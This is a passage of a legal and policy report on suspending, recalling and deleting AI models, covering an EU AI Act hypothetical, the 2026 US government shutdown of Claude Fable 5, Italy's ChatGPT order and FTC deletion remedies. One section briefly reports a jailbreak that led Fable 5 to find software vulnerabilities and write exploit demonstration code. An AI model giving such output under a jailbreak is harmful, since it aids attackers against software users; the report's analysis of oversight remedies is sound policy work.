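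Recall is more difficult. The Act defines it as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use, after the provider has made it available to "deployers", meaning people and organisations that use an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. Read literally, this definition might not cover a firm that builds a medical chatbot on Veltmar's weights, because the firm is the provider of its own system, although many patients may depend on it. Nor would it cover a hobbyist who downloaded the weights. Returning the model to Veltmar would achieve nothing in either case, since the firm or hobbyist could keep a copy.

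A court would probably interpret "recall" in Article 93 according to its purpose, as a measure to stop people using copies of the model they already have, because otherwise the word would add almost nothing to "withdraw". But since the Commission can fine a developer that disobeys, Veltmar could fairly object that the order must make clear what it requires. The Commission can avoid most of this dispute by listing the required steps in its decision, for example by naming the servers Veltmar must switch off and the companies it must notify.

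The definition helps the Commission in one respect, because a recall only has to *aim* at return or disabling. An order to recall published weights can therefore be lawful even though some copies will survive, and Veltmar could comply by taking every listed step.

Article 93 does not mention suspension, but its closest term, "restrict", could cover a temporary stop as well as milder limits, such as a ban on new customers.

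### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already forced a company to take a widely used model offline. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was available to the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

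Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. The letter required the company to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened the company with criminal and civil penalties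 if it did not comply.

Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to act. Gold's *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* attributes the figure to an unnamed source close to the company. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) gives the same figure, but the law firm represented a customer that sued over the order.

The letter did not apply to American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Customers could switch to its older models, which stayed in service.

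On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 remained offline. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, presumably returned first because the government could approve its users one by one, which nobody could do for the general public.

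Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. Mythos 5 was also available again, but Anthropic was still working with the government to readmit its wider group of partners.

#### The conditions of return

In the letter of 30 June, which Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report seeing, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, to report malicious activity, and to look for security risks and deal with them. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

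Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers any request the classifier blocks. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the product customers got back was slightly less useful. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and computing power for testing them.

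A reported bypass of safeguards prompted this security order. Commerce made no finding that Anthropic had broken a rule on compute or data. The episode is therefore good evidence of how an authority can switch off a hosted model and restore it, but not of how well a recall works as a sanction for a false declaration. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model", but this report classes the order as a suspension because no customer held the weights and access returned once the company had met conditions.

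### Was the order justified?

The government's stated reason was that the models could reach foreign military intelligence. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick named China and Russia in his letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he also said that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or pull the model. If so, the government tried a milder measure first, which makes the order easier to defend.

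Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, later defended the decision before Congress. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department.

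Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws the jailbreak exposed were minor and already known. It acknowledged that probably no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that no developer could release anything if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model. The company still said that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process.

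The central question in the dispute is how much the jailbreak added to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic later reported that at least eight other models, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If that is correct, removing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but outsiders supported its conclusion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had seen the research, said it had "some valid findings" but nothing that justified such a reaction.

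Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". This seems to conflict with the government's claim that the old safeguards were inadequate, although strong safeguards can still have one dangerous gap. Without the government's evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether the government had evidence of something worse than the demonstration Anthropic reviewed.

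#### Whether Commerce had the power

It is also unclear whether the law allowed the order. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. Officials had often used such letters to stop chip sales to China, but this one covered people who were only sending questions to a computer in the United States.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is a considerable stretch. Users of Fable 5 see its answers but not its weights or source code, and Commerce had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign company might train an imitation of the model on many of its answers, but Commerce's rules do not treat the mere possibility of access to a technology as a release of it. The military-intelligence provision that Lutnick cited also applies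 only to particular countries, while his order covered foreign nationals from all countries.

Rozenshtein considers the legal basis at least plausible, and points out that export law applies more clearly to weights than to access to a running model. Yet a control on weights would not have affected ordinary users of Fable 5, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. In November Commerce formally abolished a Biden-era control on the weights of advanced models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes new remote-access rules in the same package, but these concern computing power.

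#### The missing process

Some critics thought the government should have the power to stop a dangerous model but objected to the way it acted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary licensing system that operates after release, with no formal tests or agreed thresholds. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, accepted that national security requires discretion but criticised "the absence of any meaningful process".

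Kessler confirmed to Congress that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said that such letters did not require it. That may be legally correct, but the lack of review left the decision to one department while the administration was in open conflict with the company. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year for refusing to allow certain military uses. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that a federal judge struck down the blacklisting in August as a violation of the company's constitutional rights. This does not show that the June order was also retaliation, but a written evaluation, checked by officials outside Commerce, would have made that suspicion easier to answer.

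### Italy's order against ChatGPT

An earlier order in Italy led to a similar interruption through a more open procedure. On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Its published reasons were that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, appeared to have no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, produced inaccurate statements about individuals, and did not check users' ages. The Garante gave the company 20 days to report what it had done about these problems, and explained in the order how to challenge it in court.

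When OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, users elsewhere kept their access because a company can estimate users' location, but not their nationality, from their internet addresses. If Lutnick had restricted access from named countries instead of access by foreign nationals, Anthropic might have been able to keep the service open for most of its customers. Some people would have evaded the block with software that disguises their location, so Commerce would have had to decide whether to tolerate the remaining risk.

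On 11 April the Garante published the conditions for lifting its order. By the end of the month OpenAI had to explain its data processing, stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and let people object to the use of their data. It had until September to introduce a full age-verification system. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after the block began. The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI EUR 15 million in December 2024. OpenAI contested the fine in court.

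The Garante did not hear OpenAI before acting, so its procedure was no better than Commerce's in that respect. But the public knew within days what the company had allegedly done wrong, and within two weeks what it had to do to resume service. The case is closer than the Fable 5 shutdown to a breach of data rules by Veltmar, because the Garante acted on suspected violations of data protection law. The Garante obtained most of the changes it wanted within a month, while the fine took about 21 months.

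### What a fair emergency procedure would require

An authority that waited for a full hearing before issuing an emergency order might act too late. Some of the developer's rights therefore have to apply only after the order, but they can still be clearly defined.

The authority should give its reasons in writing, with enough evidence for the developer to reproduce the problem. If full publication would help attackers, it can give the details to the developer in confidence and publish a summary. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggested that Commerce explain the threat, the steps that would remove it and whether other models had similar flaws. Competitors need to know about similar flaws as much as Anthropic did, because they may be selling a product with the same weakness.

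How much *notice* is reasonable depends on what could go wrong in the meantime. The EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation has a usable rule, and the AI Act extends its procedural rights to developers of general-purpose models. A company normally has at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Ninety minutes' notice would be defensible if attackers were already using the jailbreak against a power grid, but it is harder to defend for a technique that many other models could match.

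An authority should also consider *interim measures* that fall short of a full shutdown. It could limit the model to approved users or ask for a filter against the specific technique. The eventual settlement over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 included both. If Commerce had limited Mythos 5 to approved users on 12 June, the organisations readmitted on 26 June could have avoided losing access for two weeks. Keeping Fable 5 available would have been harder, because the filter did not yet exist and took time to train.

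*Review* by a court has to be fast to be useful. Legion LegalTech sued 11 days after the order, and the controls ended a week later. If every suspension ends before a judge can decide, an authority may never learn whether it is exceeding its powers. One remedy is to let courts rule on an order even after the authority has lifted it.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal in a November 2026 report from Governor Newsom's administration. Officials could stop a model immediately if they had strong evidence that it was about to cause a catastrophe or that people were in real danger of losing control of it. The developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, end it when the danger has passed, and investigate the incident after every order. The proposal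 needs legislation to take effect.

The procedure also needs a *standard for reinstatement*, which was the most serious omission in the Fable 5 case. Lutnick's letter of 12 June set no test that Anthropic could pass to get its models back, and the company negotiated for more than two weeks. Spencer Fane notes that the letter of 30 June contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. An authority could instead set the test when it issues the order. Commerce might have required a filter that stopped the reported technique in 99 per cent of attempts by CAISI's testers, and set a date for the test. A fixed test also protects the authority from pressure to restore a popular product early.

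Ending a suspension once the developer meets set conditions can go wrong if testers later find a second, more dangerous way to bypass the model's safeguards. The authority should then be able to extend the suspension, but it should have to give new reasons. Without that requirement, it could keep a model offline indefinitely by adding conditions whenever the developer met the old ones.

### Can a paper breach justify an interruption?

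Veltmar declared half of its real training compute. Correcting the figure would not change what the model can do. If Veltmar had nevertheless carried out every evaluation required for a model with systemic risk, and independent experts had confirmed the results, a suspension would deprive customers of a tested product because of an error that Veltmar could correct in a day. Article 93 allows only measures that are "necessary and appropriate", and such a suspension would be neither. The Commission could fine Veltmar for the false declaration.

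In fact Veltmar did not do the evaluations, so the false figure conceals a real gap in what anyone knows about the model. That still does not prove that the model is dangerous. If the missing work takes six weeks, the AI Office has to decide whether people should use the model during those six weeks. As a rough guide, a suspension is worthwhile if

probability of serious harm during the suspension × size of the harm prevented > cost of the interruption

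Suppose that a full suspension costs Veltmar and its customers EUR 5 million a day, or EUR 210 million over six weeks, and that the harm it could prevent is EUR 10 billion. The suspension would be worth its cost only if the probability of that harm during the six weeks exceeded 2.1 per cent. That probability would be very high for a model that resembles others already tested, but it might be realistic for a model with an unusual ability to carry out cyberattacks.

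Only harm within the six weeks counts, because the AI Office can decide again when it has the results. A lower probability of harm is enough to justify a narrower measure. If Veltmar could remove most of the danger by switching off the model's ability to act on other computers, at a cost of EUR 500,000 a day, a probability of just over 0.2 per cent would be enough. The calculation is weakest where the harm is many deaths, since people will disagree about whether to put a price on them at all. A suspension prevents much less harm if Veltmar has published the weights.

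One of the Garante's complaints in the Italian case was that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data. The Garante did not have to decide whether this missing notice alone would justify a block, because it also suspected that the processing itself, which continued every day, was unlawful. A training summary that is merely late would be a weak reason to interrupt the service, since Veltmar can still publish it.

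The case for interruption is stronger if Veltmar refuses to cooperate. As long as it withholds its records or denies evaluators access, the AI Office cannot find out whether the model is safe, and waiting will not help. The Office could then order a suspension that takes effect on a fixed date unless Veltmar first provides the records or access it has refused. Veltmar would have notice and a way to keep its customers online, and the Office would not have to prove beforehand that the model is dangerous.

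## Deletion of a model built in breach of the rules

Model deletion is an order to destroy a model because of how a developer made it or how someone used it. Unlike a suspension or a recall, it is irreversible. It covers the developer's own copy of the weights, which a recall may leave intact. Some lawyers call it algorithmic disgorgement, after an older remedy that makes wrongdoers hand over their profits.

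Authorities have used deletion mostly against companies that obtained data unlawfully and may have trained models on it. Suppose that Veltmar, besides misstating its compute, had unlawfully copied the newspaper publisher's 100,000 articles. An order to delete only the articles would have little effect on Veltmar, because it would already have trained the model on them. The publisher might therefore ask a court to make Veltmar destroy the model as well.

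### The argument from unlawful gain

The usual case for deletion has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer broke a rule in making the model.
2. The model embodies what the developer gained by breaking the rule.
3. Nobody should keep an unlawful gain.
4. The developer must therefore give up the model.

The principle that nobody should keep an unlawful gain is easy to accept. If a bookkeeper steals EUR 100,000 and buys a flat that rises in value to EUR 150,000, a court can make her hand over the whole flat. Her employer lost only EUR 100,000, but she would profit from the theft if she kept the difference. But she can keep a car she bought with her salary. In *Liu v. SEC*, a 2020 case about investment fraud, the US Supreme Court limited disgorgement to the net profits from the wrongdoing, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Decision Deepens Circuit Split on Whether SEC Can Seek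 Disgorgement*.

The argument for deletion works if the developer obtained the model by breaking the rules. It is much weaker if the breach contributed only a small part of the model. It can also fail because the developer broke a rule about reporting on the model or using it, but no rule in making it. Even if the model is the product of a breach and the developer should not keep the gain, deletion does not necessarily follow. A court could instead make the developer pay the value of its gain, which would leave the model available to the people who use it.

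### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law and several privacy laws, first ordered model deletion in November 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The firm had used a Facebook app to collect information about tens of millions of people, while telling the app's users that it collected nothing that could identify them. It then trained algorithms on the data to target political and commercial advertisements. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) recounts that the FTC ordered the firm to destroy the data and any "algorithms or equations" that came from it "in whole or in part". Cambridge Analytica had already shut down and did not contest the order.

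The agency did not yet apply the idea consistently. Two months earlier it had fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without parental consent, but had let the company keep what it built with the data. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because the fine would not remove the value the data had added to YouTube's predictive algorithm.

In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app company that had trained facial recognition software on its users' pictures. According to the FTC, the company had misled users about whether they could refuse and whether it deleted their photos when they closed their accounts. Everalbum had to destroy those photos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and any models or algorithms developed even partly with the material. Chopra called this "an important course correction".

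The next order, in 2022, concerned WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the app had collected children's personal information without properly informing parents or getting their consent. The companies had to destroy the information unless parents now consented, and to destroy any models developed with it. The FTC did not allege that the companies had trained a model on the data, so there may have been no model to destroy.

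Similar orders followed in 2023 against Edmodo, an educational technology company, and Ring, which makes home security cameras. Ring could keep a model if deleting it was technically infeasible. In the same year the FTC accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa devices. It barred the company from using such recordings in future training but did not require it to delete its existing models.

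The order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which the FTC announced in December 2023, extended the remedy to a case about how a company had used facial recognition rather than how anyone had made it. Rite Aid had bought systems from two vendors to spot suspected shoplifters, and the systems had wrongly identified customers. The FTC banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years and ordered it to destroy the photos and videos it had collected, together with any models derived from them. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies that had received the images to do the same. The order did not require anyone to destroy the vendors' original systems unless they had been trained further on Rite Aid's images.

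These orders don't show how a court would treat a developer that contested deletion, because the companies either settled or, in Cambridge Analytica's case, did not respond. When Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025, no American statute dealt specifically with model deletion and no court had ruled on it. In 2021 the Supreme Court had limited the FTC's power to recover money, but Wilf-Townsend thinks the agency can still order deletion because it is not a payment and it prevents future use. Margot Kaminski, reviewing his article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, suggests that the commissioners may have been developing deletion as a replacement for the power they had lost.

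In 2026 the FTC showed signs of losing interest in deletion orders. Commissioner Mark Meador said in March that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The same day, the FTC published a privacy settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas that required neither a payment nor the deletion of any data. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require deletion either. But the agency had also omitted deletion from some earlier settlements, and Meador said that "all options are definitely on the table". American developers seem to have less reason to fear an FTC deletion order than they did in 2024, but this evidence does not show that the agency has given up the remedy.

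### The proportionality objection

Wilf-Townsend thinks the FTC's early deletion orders were plausibly reasonable, since Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum seem to have built specialised tools whose value came largely from the data they had taken. But he worries about the phrase "in whole or in part". He calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, because a single unlawful item in the training data is enough to require deletion of the whole model.

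Large language models make this a serious problem. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the same number as Veltmar's model. Wilf-Townsend calculates that the complete works of Shakespeare would make up about 0.000009 per cent of that. If OpenAI had used those works unlawfully, it would be hard to argue that they account for the model's ability to write software or translate documents. Yet the FTC's wording would require OpenAI to destroy GPT-4, as it would for a single unlawfully used blog post.

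The publisher's archive, at about 100 million tokens, is larger than Shakespeare's works but still a tiny part of Veltmar's training data. Suppose that the model is worth EUR 5 billion. If every token contributed equally, the archive's share of the value would be

(1 × 10^8) / (1.3 × 10^13) × EUR 5 billion ≈ EUR 38,000

Good journalism is probably worth more than the average web page. But even at 100 times the average value per token, the newspaper's archive would account for about EUR 3.8 million, and deleting the model would destroy roughly 1,300 times as much value as Veltmar had gained from the archive.

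A remedy this large also distorts lawsuits. If the publisher had only a 2 per cent chance of winning a deletion order, Veltmar's expected loss from a trial would be EUR 100 million. Veltmar might then pay tens of millions to settle a claim worth less than EUR 4 million. Wilf-Townsend expects private claimants to use this leverage because, unlike a public agency, they have no duty to consider whether society would be better off without the model.

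The calculation looks different if many owners have the same complaint. One newspaper's articles may be worth little to Veltmar, but all the journalism and books Veltmar copied without permission may be worth a great deal. If courts considered each claim separately, a developer could take everyone's work and tell each owner that its share was negligible. Wilf-Townsend recognises this and suggests that owners bring their claims together so that a court can weigh their combined interest.

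He proposes that a court first estimate roughly how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is probably appropriate. If not, the court should ask whether the developer broke the law knowingly, how much harm the model would continue to cause, and how much deleting it would hurt the developer and the public. It should also consider milder orders, such as requiring further training or filters on the model's output.

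He compares this to cases in which a new building turns out to extend onto a neighbour's plot. Courts often refuse to order demolition if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder did not know about the boundary, and they award the neighbour money instead. They are less lenient with a builder who knew where the boundary was, and the same should apply to a developer that knew it was using data unlawfully.

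Kaminski objects that valuing the data could remove one of deletion's main advantages, which is that nobody has to put a price on a privacy violation. This is a real drawback when the data made a substantial but partial contribution to the model, for instance when a developer further trains a lawful general model on unlawfully collected medical records. But a court can often tell, without precise calculation, that one novel contributed almost nothing to a general-purpose model, or that a face recognition system depended almost entirely on its users' photos.

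### How a model was made and how it is used

Christina Lee, a legal scholar at George Washington University, thinks the FTC has been treating two remedies as one. According to Jotwell, she distinguishes deletion based on how a developer made a model from deletion based on the harm caused by its use. The first could apply to a medical model that a company trained on stolen patient records, even if the model gives excellent advice. The second could apply to a model that the company trained lawfully but that often recommends fatal doses.

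The argument from unlawful gain supports deletion only when the breach lies in how a model was made. Lee compares deletion for harmful use to a product recall, which does not require the manufacturer to have done anything wrong. In a recall, an authority needs to show a pattern of dangerous defects, and it can begin with warnings or repairs before it stops sales. On this view, an authority should first consider whether a warning, a filter or more training would make a harmful model safe. To justify deletion, it would also need evidence about the model's behaviour, which an investigation into training data does not provide.

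The distinction helps explain an oddity in the Rite Aid order. The FTC complained about harmful use, but the order covered models derived from the images Rite Aid had collected. It could therefore have covered a harmless model trained on those images while leaving the system that had misidentified customers in use elsewhere.

Lee's other criticism is that deletion often penalises the wrong people, because many companies contribute to an AI system. One may collect the data, another train the general model, a third adapt it and a fourth sell the finished product. Suppose a data broker copied the newspaper's archive and sold it to Veltmar, falsely claiming it had permission. If a court made Veltmar destroy its model, the broker would keep its fee. A hospital that used the model to summarise patient notes would lose the tool, even though it had never dealt with the newspaper or the broker.

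In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator found that KakaoPay and Apple Pay had passed the data of about 40 million KakaoPay users to Alipay without proper consent, and that Alipay had used the data to build a model estimating how likely users were to run short of money. The regulator fined KakaoPay and Apple Pay and ordered Alipay to destroy the model. This seems sensible, since the model depended on the data and each company faced a remedy for its own part. A general-purpose model with thousands of data suppliers and millions of users would be much harder to treat this way.

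Lee accepts that deletion may be justified if the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great, but she doubts that most cases qualify. On the *Scaling Laws* podcast, Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss alternatives to deletion, including court orders restricting a model's use, changes to its output, further training and machine unlearning.

### The reply on deterrence

Defenders of deletion answer that milder remedies make it profitable to break the law. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a developer which only has to delete the original files if caught has a strong incentive to take them, because its model will already have been trained on them. The same is true of a fine smaller than the cost of a licence. FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter made the same point in 2021, writing that model deletion should send the message "Not worth it" to companies thinking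 of training on illegally collected data.

They would also measure the developer's gain differently, because a small amount of high-quality text may contribute far more to a model than its share of the tokens suggests. They would count what the developer saved by not paying for the text, plus any head start over competitors that did pay. If a licence for the newspaper's archive would have cost EUR 10 million, Veltmar gained at least that much, even if it could have built an almost identical model without the articles.

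This is a good reason to reject a fine of EUR 38,000, but it does not justify deletion. With a one-in-five chance of being caught, Veltmar would gain nothing on average from avoiding a EUR 10 million licence if the penalty were EUR 50 million. Destroying a model worth EUR 5 billion would be the right size of penalty only if the chance of being caught were one in 500. That might be realistic for one archive among thousands, given how hard it is to prove what a developer trained on. But if detection is that unlikely, a ruinous penalty falls on whichever developer happens to be caught, perhaps one that had tried harder than its competitors to obey the law.

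Deletion also does not fully remove the benefit of the head start. If unlawful copying allowed Veltmar to release its model six months early, the company has already used that time to sign customers and earn revenue, which deleting the model now would not take away. A payment based on six months' profit or a temporary ban on taking new customers would match the advantage more closely.

Wilf-Townsend accepts part of the reply. He notes that existing damages may be too small to deter, and that a company that has paid a fine can keep using a harmful model. A model that reveals people's medical histories will keep revealing them after its developer has paid, and that continuing harm is a good reason to delete it, even if the developer never made any money from the data.

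### Whether a model contains personal data

The FTC's orders depend on where a model came from, whereas European data protection law pays more attention to whether the model still contains personal data. An authority has to ask this because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the processing of personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, addressed the question in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024.

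The Board does not assume that every model trained on personal data is anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data used in training, whether directly from the model or by asking it questions. An authority has to consider all the means that somebody might reasonably use. The Board then describes three scenarios in which a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully:

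- *The same company goes on using the model, which still contains personal data.* Whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful depends on the circumstances, including whether training and use have separate purposes.
- *Another company uses the model, which still contains personal data.* That company must make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained the model lawfully, for example by checking whether an authority or court has already found an infringement.
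- *The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone puts it to use.* If using the model really involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use, and the earlier breach does not make it unlawful.

Suppose Veltmar unlawfully trained a model on the private messages of a million people. If users can get the model to repeat the messages, Veltmar is in the first scenario, and a hospital that runs its own copy of the weights is in the second. If Veltmar can show that nobody is likely to extract the messages, it is in the third scenario. Veltmar can still face a fine for the training, but the model may lawfully stay in use.

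That last result conflicts with the argument that deletion should deprive companies of unlawful gains, because Veltmar would keep a model that it had improved with data it had no right to use. The Board's opinion protects people from having their data processed, and once the model no longer contains personal data, destroying it would not protect them any further.

National authorities can order a developer to erase a model. The Board's opinion also lists fines, temporary limits on processing and erasure of the unlawfully processed part of a dataset as possible measures. If partial erasure is impossible, an authority may order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model, if that is proportionate. The authority may consider whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining. The opinion is guidance to regulators, not a judgment, and leaves most of the difficult decisions to individual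 cases.

### Whether a model is an unlawful copy

In the United States, a court that finds copyright infringement may order the destruction of items that can be used to make unlawful copies. The New York Times relied on this power when it asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models that incorporate its articles. As Wilf-Townsend points out, the statute makes destruction optional, so the judge would still have to weigh the harm to both sides and the public interest.

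A German and a British court reached different conclusions within a week of each other. The Munich case, *GEMA v OpenAI*, concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed that ChatGPT could reproduce them in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, that storing them in the weights was itself a form of copying, and that the exception in German law for text and data mining did not cover it. The judgment was open to appeal when the court delivered it.

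The Munich court granted GEMA an injunction, damages and information about the use of the lyrics. It did not order OpenAI to destroy a model, but an injunction against storing the lyrics could have much the same effect. If OpenAI cannot remove them, it might have to replace the model or stop offering it in Germany. Nine songs would then have a far larger effect than their share of the training data would suggest. This looks disproportionate under the unlawful-gain argument, but if each model is an unlawful copy, it follows from an ordinary rule against keeping such copies.

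Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country, since making the model in Britain would have involved unlawful copying. On 4 November 2025 the High Court rejected this argument. The judge accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but held that it must contain a copy and that Stable Diffusion did not store Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, and Stability did not have to destroy the model. In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal the ruling on infringing copies.

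The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court had evidence that the models could reproduce the lyrics, while the London court treated Stable Diffusion as a model that stored none of the works. Neither court held that a model is unlawful merely because its developer trained it on protected works. If Veltmar's model can reproduce the newspaper's articles, the publisher could use the Munich judgment to challenge the model itself. If it cannot, the publisher would have a better chance with a claim about the original copying.

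The American case *Bartz v. Anthropic* shows that a claim about the original copying can produce a large sum of money. Several authors sued Anthropic for using their books. In June 2025 the judge held that training on the books was fair use, which American copyright law permits, but that fair use did not cover the pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite the case to support their view that unlawful acquisition is a completed wrong that no later filter can cure. The ruling about the library is consistent with that view, but they also assume that training without permission is itself infringement, which the judge rejected on the facts before him.

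Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated copies, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. It also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from the pirate libraries, but not its models. The court gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. If a legal copy of each book would have cost $20, the settlement is about 150 times the price of buying them. A court or regulator can therefore make unlawful copying very expensive without destroying a model. Not every owner could expect as much, because this settlement reflected both the large fixed damages per work that American law provides and a class action covering hundreds of thousands of works.

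### Whether the argument carries over to compute

Veltmar's actual breach concerned compute, not data. The argument from unlawful gain is easier to apply if we ask what model Veltmar would have today if it had obeyed the law, which depends on what the rule required.

| | Unlawful training data | Missing notice above a threshold | Training above a hard cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer did wrong | Copied or collected the data | Said nothing about lawful training | Carried out the extra training |
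| What it would have if it had obeyed | A model trained on other data or under licence | The same model, or one changed after evaluation | A model trained with less compute |
| Its gain from the breach | Licence fees saved and any improvement from the data | Earlier sales and lower compliance costs | Better performance from the extra compute |
| Case for deletion based on gain | Strong if the data account for most of the value | Weak | Stronger, though an earlier copy may be enough |

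#### A missing notice

Crossing the EU's threshold is not itself unlawful, so Veltmar could lawfully have performed every operation in its training run. None of the weights therefore came from unlawful computation. An investigator could not identify any part of them as unlawfully produced, even in principle, because each stage of training adjusted the results of the earlier ones.

If Veltmar had sent its notice on time, it would probably have the same model today, but it would have spent money on evaluations and released the model later. Its gain from the breach was the extra EUR 200 million it earned by coming to market early. Deleting the model would not recover that money, and it would leave Veltmar far worse off than if it had complied. Deletion may therefore be a punishment, but it does not remove the unlawful gain. The AI Act would allow a fine on Veltmar of up to EUR 600 million, three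 times that gain.

If the evaluations would have revealed a danger so serious that Veltmar could not lawfully have released the model, all sales of the model resulted from the breach. The appropriate remedy would still depend on the danger. Veltmar should be able to keep the model if the model could be fixed. Otherwise, the reason to destroy it would be the harm people might do with it.

Article 93 of the AI Act supports the same conclusion, since its list of measures does not include destroying a model. Veltmar could presumably obey a withdrawal order and still keep the weights for research or sell the model outside the EU.

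A law could instead require permission before training above the threshold. When someone builds without planning permission, the authority can let the owner apply late, and it orders demolition mainly when it would have refused the application. Similarly, a regulator could make Veltmar apply after the fact and order deletion only if the model failed the test it should have passed before training. The regulator would also need to impose a fine, because otherwise developers would have no reason to apply on time.

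#### A hard cap

Some proposed international agreements would forbid any training above a fixed amount of compute. If the cap were 10^25 FLOP, the last 6 × 10^24 FLOP of Veltmar's training would itself be unlawful. Veltmar could not have built the finished model without exceeding the cap, and the performance added by the excess training would be its gain from the breach.

Deletion would then be easier to defend, and not only because of the developer's gain from the breach. People who want a cap usually fear what models above it could do. If a developer could pay a fine and keep such a model, rich companies and governments could pay to exceed the cap. An order to destroy the weights would enforce the ban much as confiscating a prohibited weapon does, whether or not the owner had profited from it.

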